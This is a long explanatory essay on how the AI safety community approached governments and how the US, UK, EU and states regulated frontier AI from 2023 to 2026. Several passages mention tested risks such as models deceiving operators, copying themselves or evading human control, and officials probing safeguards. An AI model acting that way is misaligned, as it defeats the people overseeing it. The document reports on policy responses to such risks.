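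Interest did not often lead to action. Many staff seemed sincerely concerned and said they were glad somebody was thinking about the problem, but had no plans to work on it. About one office in ten was considering introducing or helping to write legislation. Wasil counted roughly four people, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Many staff asked to see draft legislation, but he had none.

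The commenter with experience of Washington was less impressed, writing that power in Congress is concentrated in committees and their chairs, while the least influential offices are the easiest to visit and employ people who are good at seeming to listen. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. He had also presented loss of control as one of several dangers and rarely made it his main subject, so the meetings only partly show how officials react to the most alarming message.

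The timing also limits this evidence. Staff who welcomed him in mid-2023 had been hearing about ChatGPT for months, and CAIS had just published the statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of several AI companies. Officials might have laughed in 2019. But the British government mentioned non-aligned AGI in its 2021 national AI strategy, which suggests that a sensible advocate could have got a hearing in London well before ChatGPT. People seem to have kept fearing ridicule after any reason for it had gone.

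### One alert, ten judges

Even someone who thought alerting governments would probably help had a reason to hesitate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. The curse is that if each follows their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because the person who most overrates the action is the one likely to take it, and nobody else can undo it.

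Suppose alerting a government to AGI would do harm, and each of ten people could send the alert. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it would help, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one sends the alert is therefore about 65 percent. With 30 people, it is about 96 percent.

Bostrom and his two co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. If the ten people acted only when at least six voted in favour, they would send the harmful alert about once in 7,000 cases. This is why the reader who had discussed slowing AI for five years wanted a well-coordinated group to do it rather than "lone wolves".

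Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If an alert would help, but each of the group's ten members has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that somebody blocks it. With a majority vote, the group would fail to send it only about once in 600 cases. Wasil consulted widely and one prominent person objected, so under a unanimity rule he would not have gone. In practice the community had no vote, only a general sense of disapproval, which is closer to giving the most worried people a veto.

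These figures all assume that people make mistakes independently. Members of the AI safety community read the same posts and deferred to the same few thinkers, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, a vote would be no more reliable than one person's judgment.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong writer made a broader objection. The writer quoted Bostrom and his co-authors' admission that their principle might not have done well in the past. Mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of existing institutions. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The writer argued that conformity, fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already hold people back, so most fields need more unilateral action. Some readers answered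 that new technology was making mistakes harder to reverse. A warning to governments does seem hard to reverse, since no one can make an official forget that AGI might win a war.

By 2017, however, Bostrom, the White House committee and Musk had all discussed the danger in public. The curse is a strong argument against being the first to reveal a secret, but a much weaker one against a better-informed person joining a public discussion that Musk had started badly.

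### Nobody agreed on what would help

The calculation above assumes that most people can tell whether the alert is good or bad, but before 2023 they mostly could not. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021), Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field and found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. "Longtermist" work is motivated by concern for the very long-run future. The veterans did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. Muehlhauser thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans with more opinions.

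Grace listed several serious arguments against the view that slower AI development is safer. If developers use the available money and computers as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, with nobody able to leap ahead suddenly. Safety research may also be more productive when researchers have advanced systems to study, so a limited delay is better saved for later. Some people had argued that advanced AI would help with other threats to humanity, so getting it sooner would reduce the time spent exposed to them.

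Grace thought most of these could go either way. In favor of delay, she observed that each extra year gives eight billion people more time, and a few of them might do something useful with it. Politics and public opinion can also change quickly, as they did in February 2020.

This uncertainty explains the caution better than any single fear does. If someone is 55 percent confident that alerting governments would help, and thinks a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, the expected benefit is only a tenth of the benefit of a success. Slight damage to friendships or credibility is then enough to outweigh it. Muehlhauser reported that the same uncertainty affected his own work, because Open Philanthropy couldn't spend money on governance as quickly as it wanted without knowing which goals were worth pursuing.

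In a late-2022 survey meant to reduce this confusion, Rethink Priorities asked people in the field what they thought of funding various goals. The public announcement explains the questions but gives none of the answers, so it doesn't show whether the field had come closer to agreement since Muehlhauser wrote.

Rethink Priorities also handled the results cautiously. At first, people had to request access to a folder and follow a policy about what they could share. This was a mild restriction, since the think tank approved every request, usually within a day. It later let anyone with the link open the folder, though the sharing policy still applied. A team member said they opened it up partly because the balance of risks and benefits now looked different, and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

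The survey soon became outdated. A member of the Rethink Priorities team said that ChatGPT and other events had since opened new opportunities in policy, so readers might notice "odd omissions". In 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support among 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society for practices such as assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models. That is much more agreement than Muehlhauser had found, but the question was easier, because someone can want companies to test their models without knowing whether a worried government would make things better.

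### Quiet work with governments

The community did not avoid governments altogether. Open Philanthropy supported the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Muehlhauser singled out its research on the companies and countries that make computer chips, and on what governments could do about them, as especially informative. Open Philanthropy also created a Technology Policy Fellowship for people who wanted to work on American policy, including those who knew little about policymaking.

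Some of this work was an attempt to reduce the attention hazard. According to one participant in a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, effective altruists were involved in research showing that China's AI progress was less advanced than people in Washington generally believed. They thought this was true, and they also hoped to calm fears that were feeding an arms race. Some of the same people supported limits on exports of AI chips to China. The participant admitted that it was harder to say whether those limits made a race more or less likely, and another participant called them a central example of hawkishness. People who advised governments could not control which of their arguments officials would use.

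Others published their advice openly. Bostrom had helped to name the unilateralist's curse, but he and his colleagues began circulating *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* in 2016. The paper discussed races between developers at length and suggested that the world might do well to let somebody gain a decisive strategic advantage if that was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, which is a very clear example of an attention hazard. But it treated superintelligence as an assumption to reason from, called for more investment in global cooperation, and was written in a measured academic style that a politician could read without finding it alarmist.

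The norm discouraged raising alarm more than it discouraged contact with governments. In the LessWrong discussion about persuading researchers to stop, one person explained that most outreach on AI risk was already aimed at governments, with some at AI companies and little at the public. As this person understood it, the plan was partly to become the designated experts. In an emergency, governments sometimes accept drastic advice from experts they already trust, as they did when they locked down against COVID-19. They might not consult people who had spent the previous years organising protests.

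Muehlhauser similarly advised individuals to build credibility over many years so that they would be in a good position during "AI crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years when the most important decisions would be made. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and national security officials, especially in the United States and China, along with the biggest technology companies and perhaps a few chip makers.

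This was a sensible plan for someone who expected officials to listen only in a crisis, and its supporters took governments more seriously than Yudkowsky did. But people can go on protecting their credibility without ever using it, and Wasil worried that the community was rewarding those who gained influence and did nothing with it. The designated experts also needed something to recommend. A commenter on Wasil's account said that until recently people in AI governance had very few requests for governments. The commenter knew of someone who had been on a good track to gain influence in government but left for research because there was nothing to ask for.

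## What did governments do in 2023, and what moved them?

In 2023 officials started asking for advice about AI without waiting for a crisis. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and followed it with a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of the year the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the G7 group of rich democracies and 28 countries at a summit had all acted on the most capable AI systems. Most of these measures depended on companies cooperating voluntarily, and the danger of losing control of AI usually appeared as one of many concerns.

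### Letters, a taskforce and a Senate hearing

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

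On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, where Wasil worked, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The statement proposed no particular action, which probably made it much easier to sign than the March letter.

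Britain's response began mainly as an economic programme. On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (UK government, 2023), the money would build "sovereign" British capabilities, bring AI into public services and help the economy grow. Ministers also wanted the systems to be safe and reliable, partly so that businesses and the public would trust them, but they did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI.

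The US Senate held its first big hearing on the new systems on 16 May. The hearing required nothing of anybody, because its purpose was to gather ideas for legislation. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, opened with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from old speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. The official record, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows three witnesses offering quite different advice:

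- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability.
- Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and opposed regulating the technology itself.
- Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology, wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. He also favoured a cabinet-level American body for AI and an international agency.

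Extinction came up at the hearing, but the discussion quickly turned to jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called job losses his own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied about jobs. Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. Other senators asked about elections, advertising, personal data and whether OpenAI had trained its music software on Garth Brooks's songs.

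This evidence only partly supports either side of the older debate. Senators took up AI quickly, across party lines, and without an accident to prompt them. But one of the most interested senators misread a warning about extinction as one about unemployment, and Congress passed no law on the most capable models that year.

The British government changed its emphasis faster. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning about a race to build "God-like AI". *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation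 Model Taskforce* (UK government, 2023) lists safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit that Britain would host. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, but no law required this.

### Voluntary promises

On 21 July President Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have both outsiders and their own staff test new models before release for bias, for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and for the ability to copy themselves. Of these risks, self-copying was the closest to loss of control. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. Eight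 more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

These promises covered only models more capable than the ones already on the market, and no agency had the job of checking whether companies kept them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so openly breaking a promise carried some legal risk, but doing a little testing and calling it thorough carried very little.

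G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May and set up a joint process on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. On 30 October they endorsed a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should assess risks throughout a system's life, publish the system's capabilities and limitations, and invest in security. The risks include weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code was voluntary too, and the G7 has no body that could punish a company for ignoring it.

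### Executive Order 14110 and Bletchley

On 26 October, Sunak gave the plainest warning of the year by a head of government. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he described AI-assisted weapons, terrorism and fraud, then said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the May statement on extinction, but also said that people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk now and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

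Sunak did not propose a law. He said the British answer was "not to rush to regulate". Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a think tank, partly defended this in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (Gill and Shepley, 2023). They thought that strict rules on developing AI in one country would mostly send developers elsewhere, so such rules could only gain time. But they thought much more costly precautions might be necessary if existential threats from AGI came closer. They also warned that Britain could lose influence if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules without it.

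Biden signed Executive Order 14110 four days after Sunak's speech. Much of the 36-page order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directs government departments to write guidance, plans and reports. Its stated principles cover jobs, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy as well as safety. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as applying primarily to government, not to the private sector (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

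One part of Biden's executive order did bind companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

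Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the government's standards agency issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests for self-replication. The interim rules applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences), and to computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. By most outside estimates, no model on sale at the time had taken that many operations to train.

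The government could enforce the reporting rule because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which wilful violators can face fines or prison. But a company that reported an alarming test result could still legally release the model. The order also rested on presidential authority alone, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

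Britain hosted its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They attributed part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also discussed bias, privacy, disinformation and the needs of developing countries.

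China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. That alone went further than Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast of a discussion between two cabinet officials. But the countries promised very little. They agreed to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans but did not require it.

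On the second day a smaller group discussed having governments test new models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China is not on the list. Participants described what they "plan" to do, and no company accepted a duty to hand over a model.

Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to do much of this testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) lists loss of control as one of four areas for its first tests. Officials planned to examine whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. They also hoped to track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI, the process central to Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion. This went much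 further than the 2021 promise to assess long-term risks, since the government now had staff, money and a list of experiments.

The institute would exchange information on a voluntary basis. It was not a regulator and would not certify systems as safe or decide whether companies could release them. Ministers acknowledged that companies did most of the testing themselves and that governments had no way to verify the results. The institute could help if companies gave it access, but it could not require them to do so.

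The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Like the British institute, the American one had no power to block a release.

### The European deal

In 2023, only the EU agreed on broad, binding rules for AI developers. Its draft AI Act dated from 2021, before ChatGPT. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that two European Parliament committees had backed draft rules a week before Altman testified. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement late on 8 December.

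Under the deal, developers of general-purpose models would have to document how they built them and publish a summary of their training data. The law would presume that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, posed a "systemic risk". Developers of those models would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that broke these rules could be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. None of this applied in 2023, because the Parliament and the member states still had to approve the final text.

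The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and alignment and, like the G7 code, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Most of the law concerns other matters, such as AI in hiring, policing and credit scoring. The shared wording suggests that officials were borrowing from one another, so each new mention of loss of control is weaker evidence that another government had worked out the danger for itself.

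### What local officials and voters thought

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports how local American politicians answered the same questions before and after ChatGPT appeared. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local officials, randomly sampled elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

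| Local officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The increase in support for regulation was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for party, education and other differences. The two waves involved different people, so the survey cannot show that anyone changed their mind. But the share of Republicans, who were less keen on regulation, rose from 55 percent of the 2022 group to 59 percent of the 2023 group, which would have hidden some of the increase.

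The researchers found no significant change in most other answers, including what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance and democracy, and their support for particular policies. The question about the period up to 2100 looks like an exception, but the researchers used it for a separate experiment and left it out of their main analysis. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They seem to have become more confident that somebody should regulate it, but no clearer about how.

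In 2022, a majority of these officials already favoured regulation, while many people in the safety community expected governments to do nothing. Local politicians don't decide national policy, and agreeing with a statement doesn't commit them to anything, but as a group they did not oppose regulation in principle.

Polls also found public support for restricting AI. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to represent the population. About 51 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in favour. The difference may be due to wording, since some of YouGov's questions gave only the case for a pause, while Rethink Priorities mentioned technology leaders on both sides. Rethink Priorities also found that 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the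 Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21 percent against. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55 percent in favour and 41 percent against.

The polls do not show that voters were frightened. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and 48 percent expected it to do more good than harm, while 31 percent expected more harm than good. About 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. Voters would therefore have accepted government action on AI, but they put little pressure on politicians to prioritize catastrophic risks.

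### What moved governments to act?

Politicians who explained their actions usually pointed to the technology. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the May hearing, said that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in the institute's founding document. After Biden signed his order, the Associated Press reported that he had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries. The timing of bills in Congress is consistent with this. Hatz and colleagues note that members proposed 88 bills about AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

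Officials probably noticed AI's widespread use more than its capability. Ministers had paid little attention to GPT-3, but ChatGPT brought a better version of the same technology to the public, including politicians and their children. This is close to what Schubert and Sammy Martin had predicted, that people would react strongly once a danger was hard to miss.

A chatbot that invents legal cases does not obviously suggest a risk of extinction, and governments that reacted to ChatGPT without much contact with AI safety researchers acted on other concerns. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service for about a month in the spring over privacy. In July, China issued rules for generative AI that concentrated on controlling content and required providers to uphold "core socialist values". Visible capability can explain why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2021, but it does not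 explain why some of them wrote about losing control of AI.

Scientists' warnings explain the change better than new models do. The British taskforce is the most useful case because its purpose changed within eight weeks, between its announcement in April and Hogarth's appointment in June. No model released in that time was a big advance on GPT-4. In the same period, Hinton resigned, company heads discussed existential threats with Sunak, and hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sunak later quoted that statement and chose Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ministers might still have been absorbing what GPT-4 could do.

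Scientists and technologists had been issuing warnings for years, and Musk had failed to persuade the governors in 2017. The warnings of 2023 came from more eminent researchers and reached people who had just used ChatGPT. They were also partly an effect of the technology, as Fortune (2023) described the March letter as a response to GPT-4. New models alarmed scientists, who then told officials what to be alarmed about, so it is misleading to treat capability and warnings as competing explanations.

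The influence of company lobbying is harder to assess. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the May hearing that he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted licences because small competitors would struggle to get them. Company heads had access to governments, and the July commitments resembled what several companies already said they were doing.

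Companies also lobbied for weaker rules. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. If companies had been the main force behind the turn, we would expect weak, voluntary measures everywhere. Britain's measures and most of the White House's were like this, but the European deal was not. Lobbying therefore seems to better explain why so many measures were voluntary than why governments took an interest.

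The safety community's earlier work also influenced the content of policy. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was steering lawmakers towards distant dangers and away from present ones. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the executive order, including its reporting requirements.

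This is good evidence of access, and the RAND report is also evidence of influence on a particular rule. The fellowships are weaker evidence of influence, because paying somebody's salary does not establish what that person advised or whether a senator listened. The groundwork cannot explain the timing, because most of it was years old by 2023. But when officials suddenly wanted to act, some of the people near them had proposals about computing thresholds, model weights and testing. Advocates of quiet credibility had hoped for roughly this, except that no disaster prompted it.

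Senators also cited regret over social media. Blumenthal, Durbin and Marcus all said at the hearing that Congress had acted too slowly on it. Durbin described the old attitude as giving a new industry "breathing space" to see what happens, and said he didn't want to repeat the mistake. If this regret mattered a great deal, the response to AI was partly luck, because officials had recently been embarrassed by a different technology.

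The best evidence for deciding between these explanations would be successive drafts of the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, with dates and the names of the people who proposed each change. If the British drafts first mentioned loss of control soon after meetings with Hinton, Bengio or the company heads, that would suggest the warnings mattered, while a reporting rule that matched a RAND memo from before ChatGPT would point to earlier groundwork. Company emails could show whether executives wanted licensing or only expected it and hoped to shape it. The two-wave survey is less useful because its second wave came after ChatGPT, GPT-4, the March letter, Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing. Monthly surveys might have caught the effect of each event, but they would have had to start before 2023, when hardly anyone expected officials' opinions about AI to change so fast.

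## Did the engagement of 2023 last?

Governments did not go back to ignoring AI after 2023. But between late 2024 and the end of 2025, several of them dropped, delayed or renamed what they had started that year, and the American government stopped talking about losing control of AI. In June 2026, concerned about hacking, the American government made a company withdraw two models from use, which went far beyond anything it had tried in 2023.

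### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and pay for yearly audits. The state could have sued them if a model helped cause mass deaths or $500 million of damage through weapons, cyberattacks or crimes that it committed with little human supervision.

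Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that judging models by size and cost would miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is nearly the opposite of what pessimists had expected. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, so his stated reasons may not have been his only ones.

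President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report to the government. Three days later, he issued his own order, which made American dominance in AI the goal. Officials now worried mainly that rules would slow American companies and let China catch up.

The countries that met at Bletchley met again, as promised, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. The next summit was in Paris in February 2025, and the French hosts dropped "safety" from its name. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and President Macron advertised €109 billion of investment. The United States and Britain both refused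 to sign the closing statement. Britain complained, among other things, that the statement contained too little about national security, so it wasn't refusing out of indifference.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included examining models from rival countries for hidden weaknesses.

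The British change was smaller than it looked, because the institute kept studying loss of control and in July 2025 helped launch a £15 million research programme on alignment. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the party delayed the bill once in government.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the strict rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products. Its motive was economic, as European businesses had complained that the rules would put them at a disadvantage to American and Chinese competitors. The proposal kept the duties that had applied to developers of the most powerful models since August 2025.

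### What survived

Those duties are probably the closest thing to a direct continuation of the concerns raised at Bletchley. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. It asks signatories to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. A government body has therefore made loss of control part of the compliance work of the world's largest AI companies, which hardly anyone in the safety community was predicting in 2021.

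American states also kept their power to enforce AI laws, with some help from the Senate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. The vote doesn't show that senators were concerned about AGI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy, and many Republican governors wanted to keep their powers.

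The state laws that followed are better evidence, because they deal directly with catastrophe. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after his veto. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

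| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties on the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

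The three laws mostly require companies to describe what they are doing, and none requires permission to release a model. They require much less than SB 1047 would have. But Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so one of the duties in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 became law in another state within two years.

After the Senate refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a client note by the law firm Lathrop GPM, dates the order to December 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected California and Colorado to be the most likely targets. But an executive order can't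 repeal a state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois went ahead with its own legislation the following summer.

Government testing of new models also continued after the change of president. In June 2026 Anthropic described "nearly two years" of work with American officials on tests before release, which means the work began under Biden. Before Anthropic launched a model that month, the American government and the British institute both helped look for ways around the model's safeguards. Germany has since set up its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Its name uses "Security", the word Britain adopted in place of "Safety".

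### What brought Washington back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company itself decided to give the model only to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. But in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress treats the announcement as the start of everything the administration did about AI models that summer.

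The White House drafted an executive order on AI and invited technology executives to watch the president sign it in late May, then cancelled the ceremony hours before it began. According to the American law and national security publication Lawfare, telephone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had reportedly derailed the signing. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called nearly identical to the shelved draft. The main difference was that the government would get up to 30 days' early access to new models instead of 90.

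After treating China as the main danger for 17 months, the Trump administration decided that hacking was a serious enough threat to risk some delay, though it cut the delay by two-thirds. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* was surprised by the result and called it a fairly major win for the officials who cared about safety.

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, number 14409. Most of it is about defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities. The part about models works as follows:

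1. Agencies develop secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing will qualify.
3. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
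4. The company and the government can choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

The order's only test is for hacking ability, whereas Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. The new order would not cover a model that was good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking, though such a model might worry someone who fears losing control of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee mentions models that can carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input", which is a little closer to the concern about losing control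 but is still about cyberattacks.

The new order is better designed in one respect. Biden's threshold was based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sounder basis. A later government could also extend the test to other dangers. But officials can only test a model that already exists, whereas they can count computing power while a company is still planning the model.

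### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its latest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were. The ban, which the order doesn't mention, included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Since the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both versions for everyone.

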